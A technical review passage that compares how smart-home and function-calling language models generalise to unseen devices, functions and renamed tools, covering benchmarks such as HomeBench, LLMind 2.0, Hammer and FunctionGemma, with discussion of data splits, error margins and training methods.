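New homes and unseen capabilities were Trail's two weakest categories, and the fine-tuned model also scored below 70% on both. Unseen capabilities include familiar devices with a function added or removed, and devices that combine two familiar types. A known device type can therefore be about as difficult as a new home when its functions change.

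Fine-tuning on familiar devices still helped in new homes with unfamiliar ones. The fine-tuned model scored 67.0% there, compared with 55.5% for the same model with prompting alone. This 11.5-point advantage was much smaller than the 40-point advantage on Trek-Base.

The prompted model did 6 points better in the new homes than on Trek-Base, which suggests that the new homes are not harder in general. They have at most 30 devices, while HomeBench's have at least 47, and a shorter registry may be easier to search. The fine-tuned model's 23-point fall is therefore more likely to be because the new homes differ from its training data than because the requests are harder in general.

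VCU-LLM, another system the group tested, did far worse. It combines a fine-tuned model of about one billion parameters with stored sample requests and a hand-written dictionary of verbs. It scored 84.9% on Trek-Base and 87.5% on new vocabulary, but only 11.5% in new homes. So a system can handle new command formats well and still fail in a home with new rooms and devices.

### Unseen layouts with familiar parts

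A new home has an unfamiliar layout even if all its device types are familiar. To measure the effect of layout alone, Masood and colleagues retrained Trail on 80 of HomeBench's 100 homes and tested it on the other 20. They also tested both versions of Trail on Trek-Robust's new homes, which neither had seen in training.

| Training homes | 20 HomeBench homes left out | New homes in Trek-Robust |
|---|---|---|
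| 100 | 85.9% | 68.5% |
| 80 | 86.0% | 69.5% |

Leaving out the 20 homes did not change Trail's score on them, so Trail does not need to have seen a particular arrangement of rooms and devices. Its score in the new homes was about 17 points lower in both cases. The drop must come from some difference between those homes or their requests and HomeBench's.

New device types are one of several possible explanations. The new homes also have new room names, and most rooms contain two or three devices of the same type, such as a ceiling light and a desk lamp. HomeBench names each device after its type, so its training data gave Trail few examples of choosing between two lights in one room. Some requests in the new homes are also deliberately ambiguous.

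The test data could help separate these causes. GPT-5 had to mark every new-home request whose correct output contains a device type or function name that HomeBench lacks. Masood and colleagues report only one score for the whole category, so it is unknown what share of requests was marked and whether systems did worse on them. Comparing the marked and unmarked requests within the same 20 homes would give a better estimate of the effect of new device types.

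The group did not repeat the 80-home experiment with the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, so Trail's result does not show whether a model that writes whole commands would also handle an unseen layout.

### Sample size and the making of the test

Each category has too few requests to show modest differences reliably. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score p on n independent requests as √(p(1 − p)/n). For Trail's 68.5% on 200 new-home requests, this is 3.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±6.4 points. Trail leads the fine-tuned model in new homes by 1.5 points, or three requests.

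In new homes, the fine-tuned model scores 11.5 points higher than the prompted one. The margin of error for this difference would be about ±9.5 points if the two scores came from independent samples, so the benefit of fine-tuning is probably real. However, the requests come from only 20 homes, and one confusing home can affect about ten requests. Miller shows that such grouping can make the true standard error on some tests up to three times as large as an estimate that ignores it. But both models answered the same requests, and this usually makes a comparison more precise.

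GPT-5 also determined the correct answers for about 1,400 of the 2,000 requests. It was instructed to give a reason for each answer and to check the original HomeBench answer, but the group gives no error rate. If a few per cent of the answers were wrong, the 31-point gap on new vocabulary would hardly change, but the order of the two systems in new homes could easily reverse.

Masood and colleagues also designed Trail and the test, and chose the weight of each category. Without the missing-information and state-dependence categories, Trail would score about 83% overall and the fine-tuned model about 78%.

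Results for the other systems also depend on the test. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) reports that its smart-home assistant got 86.7% of direct commands right in a home with 12 devices. Masood and colleagues' reconstruction of the assistant, tested with a different language model and much larger homes, scored 46.9% on requests in HomeBench's original wording.

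## LLMind 2.0: holding out a tenth of 1,200 invented devices

HomeBench's training data cover only 15 device types. In *LLMind 2.0*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to invent 1,200 devices, fine-tuned a very small language model on 1,080 of them, and tested it on the other 120. The model filled in the arguments correctly for every function of those 120 devices.

LLMind 2.0 tested its model on 120 unseen devices, while HomeBench added only two new device types. However, the LLMind 2.0 model had less to do, because other parts of the system choose the device and the function. LLMind 2.0 also split the devices at random, so most test devices probably closely resembled some in the training data.

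### From a subtask to a command

LLMind 2.0 controls networked devices such as warehouse robots and Wi-Fi adapters. A large coordinating model, GPT-4 in the experiments, breaks a user's request into subtasks and sends each one as an ordinary sentence to the device that should carry it out. For example, it might send a Wi-Fi adapter the instruction "Set CSMA log_cw_min to three and set log_cw_max to six", which changes how long the adapter waits before transmitting. Software attached to the device then turns the sentence into a command.

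The software first looks for the right function. An embedding model converts each function's description into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the subtask. The software then computes the cosine similarity between the subtask's list s and each function's list f:

cos(s, f) = (s · f) / (|s| × |f|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The software picks the function with the highest result.

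Next, a fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 0.6 billion parameters, extracts the argument values from the subtask. Du and colleagues give the example of a function called `AC_Setup`, for which the correct output is (26, 2). The description and subtask below are illustrative:

```
Function:  AC_Setup(temperature, fan_level)
           Sets the target temperature in °C and the fan level (1-3).
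Subtask:   "Set the air conditioner to 26 degrees and the fan to level 2."
Output:    (26, 2)
```

The model has to output the values in the order the function takes them, so the output would still have to be (26, 2) if the subtask mentioned the fan first. Finally, the system joins the function name and the values into the call `AC_Setup(26, 2)`.

The coordinator therefore chooses the device, and the matching step chooses the operation and the argument. The fine-tuned model supplies only the values, so its score on unseen devices does not measure whether the other parts of a command are correct.

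### How GPT-4 invented the devices

To build the dataset, Du and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to act as a device manufacturer. It generated 1,200 invented devices with 40 functions each, then a subtask for every function. This produced 48,000 examples, with 43,200 for the 1,080 training devices and 4,800 for the 120 test devices.

All 40 functions of a device are in either the training set or the test set. This is stricter than HomeBench's main test, where the training and test requests come from the same homes. It is also stricter than the test in an earlier version of the LLMind 2.0 paper, which combined an action, a setting and a value into short sentences and held out a random tenth of them. The settings had meaningless names, as in "Set the device's GGCNL to 79, and make the device's WSD work on 42", for which the answer was "79,42".

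A short program could solve that example by listing the numbers in the order they appear. Even so, Qwen3-0.6B scored as low as 37.1% on the earlier test before fine-tuning and 100% afterwards, while large models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored below 100%. Since the task was little more than copying numbers, the small model probably improved partly by learning the expected output format. The same may be true of the test with invented devices.

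### Results on the 120 test devices

An example counts as correct only if all of its values are right and in the right order. This measures exact match on the list of arguments, not on the whole command.

| Model | Correct argument lists |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, before fine-tuning | 54.77% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |

The fine-tuned model is small enough to run on modest hardware, so matching GPT-4 is useful in practice. But the test is too easy to separate the two models. GPT-4 also wrote the subtasks, so their phrasing is likely to be phrasing that GPT-4 handles well.

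Du and colleagues do not break these scores down by the number of arguments. A model that gets each argument's value right 86% of the time, independently, would score 86% on functions with one argument but only 55% on functions with four. The 54.77% could therefore come from a model that gets nearly half of all values wrong or from one that makes most of its errors on functions with many arguments.

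A model with a perfect score may also still have a small error rate. If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, or 0.06% for 4,800 examples. However, examples for the same device are similar, and a model might fail only on certain devices. If each device counts as one trial, the limit is 3/120, so the model could still have trouble with up to 2.5% of the devices that GPT-4 would invent in the same way.

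The matching step makes more errors. With 40 functions to choose from, it finds the right one more than 90% of the time, compared with 2.5% expected from guessing, even though the embedding model had no training on the invented devices. But at 90%, one command in ten would call the wrong function, however well the fine-tuned model filled in the values. The matching rule also has no equivalent of Trail's "none" option. It always selects the function with the highest similarity, even if the user asks for something the device cannot do.

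The group's warehouse experiment gives some idea of how the model performs outside its own dataset. Robots search shelves for empty spaces, using functions such as `move_to_shelf`. Of 1,000 runs, 23 failed because the fine-tuned model extracted a wrong value, errors that Du and colleagues attribute to its limited generalisation.

The error rate per command was probably much lower than 2.3%, because most runs involve several robots. In the earlier version of the paper, the group ran the task 100 times for each number of robots from one to ten, and the paper's example gives each robot two subtasks. If the 1,000 runs followed this pattern, they would contain 11,000 subtasks, and 23 errors would be about 0.2% of them. That is still more than three times the 0.06% limit from the invented devices. The errors may have come from the robots' functions or from the wording of the subtasks, which the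 coordinator wrote afresh.

### Close relatives on both sides of the split

If GPT-4 invents 1,200 devices, it will probably invent several thermostats. They may have different names, but most will have a function for setting the temperature. If a random split puts one thermostat in the test set and the others in the training data, the model is tested on a new device of a type it was trained on.

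A random split is unlikely to keep a device type out of the training set if GPT-4 invented several devices of that type. If it invented m devices of one type and one of them is in the test set, the probability that all the others are there too is roughly 0.1^(m − 1). This is 10% for a type with two devices, 1% for three, and 0.01% for five. The split therefore tests unseen device types only to the extent that GPT-4 invented types it rarely repeated.

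Language models repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They converted the answers into embeddings and compared each model's answers to the same question. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to different questions had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question, and they show that different prompting makes the answers more varied. High similarity scores therefore do not prove that GPT-4 invented the same thermostat many times. Its output would also depend on whether the group kept asking for "a device" or named a different product category each time.

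Evidence from invented software tools is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' results. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) reports that more than 75% of the tools in existing datasets only retrieve information. For datasets written entirely by language models, it attributes this to the models' preference for common functions.

Research on peptides, short chains of amino acids, shows how much a score can be inflated when test items resemble training items. *Refnd* (2026) compares models that predict how well peptides work against microbes. With a random split, a neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.664 with the measured values, and a simple linear model's had a correlation of 0.599. Much of the correlation came from test peptides that closely resembled training peptides. With a split that separated similar peptides, the network's lead shrank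 from 0.065 to 0.022, so the resemblance had also exaggerated the gap between the models.

The effect on LLMind 2.0 may be smaller because the subtask usually contains the answer. A model trained only on thermostats could probably copy the 180 from "heat the oven to 180 degrees". Training on related devices would help more where the value depends on a convention, for instance if "medium" means 2 for one fan and 50 for another.

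Removing exact duplicates would not be enough to show that a model can control new types of device. In *UniToolCall* (2026), researchers removed every test function from the training data, and the model's score on multi-step requests stayed at 22.4%. They conclude that the model can use new functions, but it could have got the same score by learning from similar functions that remained in the training data.

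*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) measures "within-distribution cross-app generalization" on new apps from the generator that produced its training apps, and tests broader generalisation on separately built benchmarks. By the same standard, LLMind 2.0's test is in-distribution, even though the devices are unseen.

### Grouping devices before the split

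A harder test would put all devices of the same type in either the training set or the test set. Researchers would label each of the 1,200 devices with a type, such as thermostat or pet feeder, and then choose types at random for the test set. If there were 100 types with 12 devices each, they would train on 90 types and test on 10.

Grouping devices by type name alone would not be enough, because a thermostat and an oven can both have a `set_temperature` function. The researchers could also compare the function descriptions, using embeddings as LLMind 2.0 does for matching, and group devices whose functions are very similar. They would then have to check the result, because in the peptide study one clustering program separated the data better than a random split but still left some pairs above its similarity limit.

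Other researchers already split their data by group. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) describes a test of AI tutors that keeps all variants of a question together, so that none leaks from the development set into the test set. In *GenTool*, He, Neville and colleagues (2025) group each software tool with a weaker version of it and the requests for both. But for some tests they deliberately train the model on the weaker version and test it on the stronger one, so their "unseen" tools can be very similar to tools in the training data.

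*CAD2DMD-SET* (2025) suggests how large the difference could be. It tests how well a model reads instrument displays after training on synthetic images of six device types. The model scored 91.45% on power supplies when the training images included them, 72.94% when they did not, and 41.58% without any fine-tuning. Training on the other five types produced 63% of the full improvement. Reading a display is a different task from writing a command, and the experiment left out only one type, but the model clearly learned something general as well as something specific to power supplies.

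The score would then depend on only a few device types (10 in this example), as with HomeBench's beds and pet feeders, unless researchers held out different types in turn.

They could also learn from the existing split without training a new model. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorted test tools into three groups by how similar their documentation was to that of the training tools. When a request required tools from all three groups, a model trained only on correct solutions called tools from the most similar group too often.

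In LLMind 2.0, the fine-tuned model made no errors on the 120 test devices, including any that were unlike its training devices. The number of such devices is unknown, but measuring how similar each test device is to its nearest training device would show it. The perfect score would be much better evidence that the model can control unseen device types if 30 of the 120 had no close relative in the training set than if only two did.

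### Variety and tests from another source

Training a model on invented devices is still promising if the devices differ enough. *DIVE* (2026) compares two ways of expanding the training data for models that use software tools. One kept 12,000 examples but drew the tools from four subject areas instead of one. The other kept the same tools and increased the examples from 12,000 to 48,000. Adding subject areas helped more on unseen tools, while adding examples mainly helped on familiar tasks. For LLMind 2.0, this suggests that the number of distinct device types matters more than the total of 48,000 examples.

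Invented tools are easy to generate in large numbers. *SynthTools* (2025) presents 73,883 of them. Researchers need a test from another source to find out whether training on invented tools carries over to tools that the generator did not produce.

Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind at Apple in *Simulate to Generalize*. They had language models invent 1,062 functions for 65 apps in 12 subject areas. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on tasks that used those functions, then tested them on AppWorld and OfficeBench, two benchmarks that other researchers had built with different apps. Fine-tuning improved scores by up to 50.0% on AppWorld and 36.7% on OfficeBench.

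These gains are stronger evidence of transfer than a perfect score on devices from the same generator, because the people who built the benchmarks had no part in inventing the training apps. But the gains do not show that the models can handle entirely new types of app. The 12 subject areas include productivity and document authoring, so some of the training apps probably resemble the office software in OfficeBench.

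## Chain-of-Tools and Hammer: remembering function names or reading descriptions

LLMind 2.0 finds a function by comparing its written description with the request, so it can use a new function without further training. The alternative is to give the model a separate output token for each function and train that token on sample requests. This model can learn details that a description omits, but it cannot select a function added after training.

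Most models that write commands as text fall between these two designs. They can write any name in the registry, but training makes them more likely to write familiar ones. Two papers tested how models handle general software functions when the function or its name is unfamiliar. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Tools*, matched questions to descriptions and found the right function for about one in ten questions that needed a function absent from training. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Models via Function Masking*, replaced function and argument names with random strings, which reduced one model's correct answers by more than a quarter. They also developed a training method that makes this drop smaller.

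### A token for each function

*ToolkenGPT* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives every function its own token, alongside the word fragments that a language model can already output. The model scores each possible next token by the product w · h, where h is an internal vector that represents the text so far and w is a stored vector for that token. It converts the scores into probabilities with the same formula as Trail's decision model, summing over all ordinary tokens and all function tokens. Training changes only the vectors for the functions. Once the model outputs a function token, it receives a few sample calls of that function and fills in the arguments.

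Suppose a home system has tokens for `turn_on` and `start`, and the user says "give the cat her dinner". If the two scores w · h are 1 and 3, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, ignoring ordinary words. A new feeder's `dispense` function has no vector, so it is left out of the sum and has zero probability, even if the prompt describes it. A developer could add a vector of zeros for it, but its score would be 0 for every request until the vector is trained on examples.

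A developer can add a function to ToolkenGPT with few examples, but must still run a training step. In a test with 30 database lookups, ToolkenGPT chose the right one 56% of the time after 10 training examples per function and 95% after 40. When ChatGPT wrote the examples, accuracy was 36% and 52%.

However, examples can teach rules that a description leaves out. Hao and colleagues also tested ToolkenGPT in VirtualHome, a simulated household, with one token for each of 25 actions and 32 objects. When the task was "sit at desk", the prompted models tried to sit on the desk, which the simulator does not allow. ToolkenGPT had learned from other tasks to choose the chair. It completed 68% of the 50 test tasks, while the same language model completed 20% with prompting alone and the best of the other methods completed 38%.

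### Choosing by description

Chain-of-Tools leaves the language model unchanged and trains three small networks that use its internal vectors. At each point in the answer, the first determines whether to call a function. The second converts the question and the answer so far into a vector q. The third converts each function's name and description into a vector t. The system picks the function with the highest dot product q · t, and the language model then writes the arguments.

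The third network can immediately compute a vector for a new function using only its name and description. Training raises the score of the correct function for each question and lowers the scores of the other functions in the same batch of 16 questions. The system is therefore trained to choose among a few functions but tested on choosing among many more.

Wu and colleagues turned 1,836 relations in a knowledge base, each linking one person, place or thing to another, into lookup functions. The training questions covered 999 of them, and the other 837 appeared only in the test, in 1,066 questions. Chain-of-Tools ranked the correct new function first in 10.41% of these questions and among its top five in 33.68%. ToolkenGPT scored 0.0%. On questions about functions covered in training, Chain-of-Tools scored 35.1% and ToolkenGPT 23.8%. Both systems used Llama 2, an open model from 2023.

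The candidates evidently included familiar functions as well as new ones, because the researchers counted how often a familiar function was called in place of a new one. If all 1,836 functions were candidates, a random guess would be right 0.05% of the time. Chain-of-Tools did far better, but it would still call the wrong function for nine out of ten questions. A larger model could choose from Chain-of-Tools' top five candidates, but the correct function would be missing from those five two thirds of the time.

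These figures are weak evidence of how often the same method would fail in a home, which has far fewer functions. LLMind 2.0's matching step was right more than 90% of the time with 40 candidates. Many of the knowledge-base relations are also very similar. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the questions because the short originals often gave too little information to tell the relations apart.

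ToolkenGPT's 0.0% follows from its design, so it is a weak baseline. A better baseline would be an embedding model with no training on these functions, like the one in LLMind 2.0. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether training on the 999 familiar functions helped Chain-of-Tools find the other 837, or whether Llama 2 could already match questions to descriptions about as well without it.

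### Familiar functions in place of new ones

When ToolkenGPT should have called a new function, it kept calling the same small group of familiar ones, while Chain-of-Tools spread its mistakes over many functions. Wu and colleagues conclude that their system learns to distinguish functions instead of remembering them.

The evidence that Chain-of-Tools favours functions from its training data is incomplete, because the paper plots the mistaken calls to each of these familiar functions but gives no total. Each question has 1,835 possible wrong answers, and 999 of them are familiar functions, so if a system chose wrong answers at random, 54% of its errors would be calls to familiar functions. Only a higher share would show that Chain-of-Tools favours them.

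Other models do show such a bias, including the one that Gao and colleagues trained only on correct solutions. *Toolcompass* (2026) suggests one reason. After standard reinforcement learning on simulated phone and office apps, a model's internal representations of its calls were grouped mainly by app, and much less by what the calls did. If the same happens with devices, training a model to use `set_mode` on an air conditioner may not help it much with `set_mode` on a bed.

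### What happens when the names change

Lin and colleagues, from the phone maker OPPO and two universities, first posted *Hammer* in 2024 and gave their models the same name. They had noticed that function-calling models did well on some benchmarks and badly on others, and they suspected that the models relied too much on function and parameter names. For example, a model that has learned that `timeout` takes a number of seconds may write `10` for a new function that requires the text "10s".

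To test this, they replaced the names with random strings in 294 requests from Seal-Tools, a benchmark of everyday software functions. The descriptions still contained everything needed to choose a function and fill in its arguments. The table compares Hammer with xLAM, a function-calling model from the software company Salesforce.

| Names replaced | xLAM, correct answers | Hammer, correct answers |
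|---|---|---|
| None | 187 | 228 |
| Function names | 174 | 213 |
| Argument names | 148 | 213 |
| Both | 133 | 212 |

xLAM lost 54 correct answers when both kinds of name changed, and Hammer lost 16. For xLAM, the argument names mattered three times as much as the function names. It also refused 33 more requests that it could have carried out, which accounts for most of its loss. A model that controls devices might over-refuse in the same way when a new device has unfamiliar names, even if the registry explains them.

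### Function masking, step by step

Hammer's training method, function masking, makes names useless as a clue in some of the training examples. Here is how it would change an example about a light:

```
Before
  set_brightness(level, fade=2)
     Sets the brightness of the bedroom light.
     level: brightness in per cent, from 0 to 100
     fade:  duration of the change in seconds
  Request: "dim the bedroom light to 50"
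  Answer:  set_brightness(level=50)

After
  qT7vLx2(Rb9mKe, w4ZpHa)
     Sets the brightness of the bedroom light.
     Rb9mKe: brightness in per cent, from 0 to 100
     w4ZpHa: duration of the change in seconds (default 7)
  Request: "dim the bedroom light to 50"
  Answer:  qT7vLx2(Rb9mKe=50)
```

1. A program replaces the function's name with a random string of letters and digits, about 5 to 15 characters long.
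2. It does the same with the name of each argument.
3. It changes any default value at random and moves it into the argument's description.
4. It puts the new names into the correct answer.

The request and the descriptions stay the same. Memorising `qT7vLx2` doesn't help, because the string is unlikely to occur again. To answer correctly, the model has to connect "dim" with "sets the brightness" and copy the name beside that description.

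Lin and colleagues masked about a third of the examples before each pass through the training data. In a smaller experiment, they fine-tuned a model on Seal-Tools with different shares of masked examples. Masking a larger share slowed learning on Seal-Tools but improved transfer to a different benchmark.

### What masking and refusal examples added

Hammer and xLAM started from different pretrained models, so masking is not the only difference between them. A fairer comparison uses the same pretrained model twice, once with xLAM's training data and once with Hammer's full method. The scores below are average F1 percentages for functions and arguments across five tests from four benchmarks.

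| Pretrained model | No fine-tuning | xLAM's data | Hammer's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 59.84 | 74.48 | 76.21 |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | 42.25 | 68.96 | 71.35 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 52.67 | 64.72 | 66.20 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement, and Hammer's method added 1.5 to 2.4 points. Most functions in these benchmarks have readable names, so the scores probably understate the benefit for functions with unusual names. Hammer's training data also differs in a second way, so the scores do not isolate the effect of masking.

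That difference is 7,500 added examples in which no function fits the request. The group made them by deleting the correct function from the list in existing examples and changing the answer to an empty list. Without these examples, the 7-billion-parameter Hammer recognised 16 of 1,115 requests that no available function could fulfil. With them, it recognised 745, but it also wrongly refused 35 of about 2,480 requests that an available function could fulfil, up from none.

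A model trained only on requests that an available function can fulfill learns to call a function every time. In a home without a pet feeder, it might respond to "feed the cat" by starting the robot vacuum. Adding more refusal examples made the model worse at calling functions, and overall results were best when these examples made up about 10% of the training data. The best share may differ for other models and data, according to Hammer. HomeBench's training data contain a much larger share of impossible requests.

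### Do newer models still depend on names?

Two papers from October 2026 reach different conclusions, partly because they address different questions. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) renamed the correct function in about 1,000 requests, for instance from `send_email` to `msg_dispatch`, and left its description unchanged. Two small open models then chose a wrong or non-existent function in about 50% of requests, up from about 20%. In four stronger recent models, the rate rose from 4–9% to 20–31%.

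One cause is that models are already biased toward certain names. When the group removed the list of functions and asked for a call ten times, the most common name accounted for 61% to 78% of the answers on average, depending on the model. The stronger this bias was, the more often the model chose wrongly after a function was renamed. In one example, a model called a function by its old name although only the new one was on the list. A system like Trail cannot make that error because it selects a line from the registry.

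Training can make the problem worse or shift it elsewhere. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, chose the wrong function under four conditions. Gorilla fine-tunes the model on functions with their standard names. RoTTuning trains it on altered names, much as function masking does. EscapeGuard, the group's own method, detects when a listed function conflicts with the model's expectations and makes the listed names and descriptions influence the output more.

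| Method | Standard | New name | Reworded description | Similar functions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 50.4 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
| Gorilla | 13.2 | 58.9 | 34.5 | 42.3 |
| RoTTuning | 14.5 | 35.3 | 35.2 | 43.1 |
| EscapeGuard | 7.5 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 24.3 |

Gorilla's result shows that fine-tuning can improve a model's score on familiar functions while making it less able to use renamed ones. RoTTuning reduced errors with new names but increased them when the description changed or similar functions were present. This supports Hammer's basic idea, but a model trained with masking may come to depend on the wording of descriptions instead of names. EscapeGuard did best in all four conditions, although its detector had already learned from other examples of renamed functions.

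In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) found that function names had much weaker effects. They gave five current models lists of functions that could all fulfil the request and changed one element at a time. The arguments had the largest effect. In a choice between two email functions, renaming the argument `to` as `recipient_id` reduced a function's share of the choices to 1–10%, while renaming it `receiver` left it at 35–51%.

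This experiment measures preferences among correct options, so it does not contradict the errors that Qi and colleagues found. It suggests that names can contain useful information. The requests gave an email address, and `recipient_id` implies that the function needs a different identifier. When a request also asked for a copy to go to a second person and only one function could send it, all five models chose that function.

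Function names in the prompt can also override the names a model would otherwise be expected to use. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers swapped the names of functions, then altered each model's internal activity to push it towards a particular function. Five of the seven models output the name printed in the list rather than the name a reader would expect for that function.

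### Descriptions, state and limits in a home

Examples in which no function fits should be easy to adapt to home control, because a device registry is also a list of functions. Home-control models probably depend on familiar names too, which would help explain why the fine-tuned model in Trek-Robust did badly with new vocabulary.

Function masking is harder to transfer because it needs good descriptions. A registry in HomeBench's layout lists functions such as `set_brightness(int)` without describing them. Masking would turn that entry into `qT7vLx2(int)`, and nothing in it would show that the function dims a light. Lin and colleagues warn that masking may do harm when descriptions are short, and it did not help their smallest model on the benchmark with the shortest descriptions. Developers would first have to write a description for every function in the home, which would lengthen an already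 long registry.

A tool with a new name is also an easier test than a tool that does something new. *AdaReasoner* (2026) reports on a model that uses image-processing tools. Its training method raised the score on an unseen task from 28.09 to 78.91 when the test used completely different tool definitions, but the tools still did the same things as before. The test is therefore more like controlling a bed with a renamed `turn_on` function than controlling a pet feeder that dispenses food.

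Unlike translating a sentence, home commands also depend on the device's current state and limits. A model could find the right function from its description and still send an out-of-range value. Neither the test of Chain-of-Tools on new functions nor Hammer's test with random names covers such errors.

The registry may omit some of a device's behaviour. For example, it may not record that a feeder ignores `dispense` while its lid is open. In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish this problem from unfamiliar names and formats. They had a model explore websites before giving it any tasks, record what each action did and add these notes to its prompt. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 2% to 23% on 48 tasks that involved several websites.

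Gao and colleagues likewise found that letting a model try out tools helped most when the tools were unfamiliar. Their tools were software, but a trial call to a real device can release food or unlock the front door. A home system would need a simulator or a list of functions that are safe to try.

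## FunctionGemma and String: phone actions and apps missing from the training data

A phone also has a list of functions. A model that runs on the phone itself must be small, and developers usually fine-tune it for the job. Fine-tuning can lower its accuracy when the phone gains new functions. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026), in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, tested a small Google model on fifteen phone functions. The model got 29.3% of requests right, while a version already fine-tuned on seven phone actions got 17.2%.

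Song, Kwak and Chang (2026) report a more encouraging result in *String*. They fine-tuned four larger models to use apps through one uniform interface, and three of them then solved more tasks in a test that included unfamiliar apps. However, the test had only 20 tasks.

### Google's seven functions and fifteen others

FunctionGemma has 270 million parameters, less than half as many as the small model in LLMind 2.0. Google first trained it on general function calling. Unsloth's *functiongemma-270m-it*, a copy of Google's model card, lists definitions of common web functions among the training data. Google's release announcement, *FunctionGemma* (2025), recommends the model to developers who have a defined set of actions and are ready to fine-tune.

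Google's training data for phones includes seven functions, which turn the flashlight on, turn it off, create a contact, send an email, show a place on a map, open the Wi-Fi settings and create a calendar event. Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions* explains that each example gives the model this list along with the user's request.

Rezagholizadeh and Samiee wrote a second list of fifteen functions. Twelve do things that Google's functions don't, such as placing a call, taking a screenshot, setting the screen brightness or opening an app. The other three do the same things as Google's functions for turning the flashlight on, turning it off and sending an email, but the flashlight functions have different names and the email function has an extra option.

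A larger language model wrote about 300 requests for each function and about 5,000 that combine several functions. A program then checked that the answers used real functions and the right argument types. This produced about 9,500 examples, 965 of them for testing. Every prompt lists the fifteen functions with their descriptions.

The table shows exact-match scores in per cent. Unlike in Trek-Base, the calls also have to be in the right order.

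| Version of FunctionGemma | Fifteen new functions | Google's seven functions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.3 | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuned on Google's data | 17.2 | 90.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the new data | 76.5 | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuned on both | 76.5 | 82.3 |

Fine-tuning on Google's data raised the score on Google's functions by more than 31 points but lowered it on the new functions by 12. With 965 requests, the margin of error for that drop is less than four points, so chance doesn't explain it.

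### How specialising lowered the score

Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong function. The base model named all the right functions in 48.8% of the new requests, and the version trained on Google's data did so in 35.0%. That version was also worse at filling in arguments. When its function names were right, its arguments were right about half the time, compared with 60% for the base model.

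Rezagholizadeh and Samiee suggest that the specialised version calls functions it knows from training, such as `open_wifi_settings`, instead of the correct new ones. They do not count these calls, but their scores are consistent with this. In 16% of requests, the specialised version's arguments matched the answer key although a function name was wrong, compared with 11% for the base model. This happens when a model replaces one function that takes no arguments with another, for instance by opening the Wi-Fi settings when the user asks about Bluetooth.

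The flashlight shows the problem most clearly, because both lists have functions for it. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent.

| Function | Base model | Trained on Google's data | Trained on new data | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `turn_on_flashlight` (Google) | 69.4 | 95.3 | 48.2 | 90.6 |
| `turn_off_flashlight` (Google) | 80.2 | 97.8 | 70.3 | 94.5 |
| `turnOn_light` (new) | 31.5 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
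| `turnOff_light` (new) | 100.0 | 28.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Training on one pair of names made the model worse with the other pair, in both directions. The base model handled every request in the `turnOff_light` group, but the specialised version failed more than two thirds of them, even though its training included turning off a flashlight. Some of these failures may involve other functions, because requests are grouped by the first call in each answer. For example, a request to turn on the flashlight and take a screenshot counts as a failure in the flashlight row even if only the screenshot goes wrong.

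Google's training data gives the same list of functions in every example, so a model can memorise that "flashlight on" means `turn_on_flashlight` and get every example right without using the list. HomeBench's varied homes make this kind of memorisation less likely.

Small models can memorise such a list. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), a fine-tuned model planned how to use a set of tools without any descriptions in its prompt. It reached an F1 score of 0.635, compared with 0.47 for the original model with the descriptions and zero without them. Memorising saves a lot of prompt text when the tools never change, but the model's knowledge becomes incomplete when a new tool is added.

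Ji (2026), in *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma*, warns that developers who sort their examples by function and split the file in the middle may train the model entirely on one function and test it on another. Ji predicts "catastrophic performance" but gives no score.

### Training on the new functions

Rezagholizadeh and Samiee next fine-tuned the base model on their own data, which raised its score on the new functions from 29.3% to 76.5%. The higher score is no longer out-of-distribution, because the training and test requests use the same fifteen functions, come from the same generator, and were split by individual request. It measures how well a very small model can learn these functions, not how well it would handle functions missing from its training data.

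This version named every function correctly, so all its errors were in the arguments. It failed every request in the phone-call group, mainly because it left out `dial_call`, which determines whether the phone calls the number directly or only opens the dial pad. It reached 100% under a more lenient scoring rule that forgives such omissions. But as described, that rule would accept a missing `dial_call` even when the user asked for a direct call. It would also accept a text message without its text, because the message is an optional argument.

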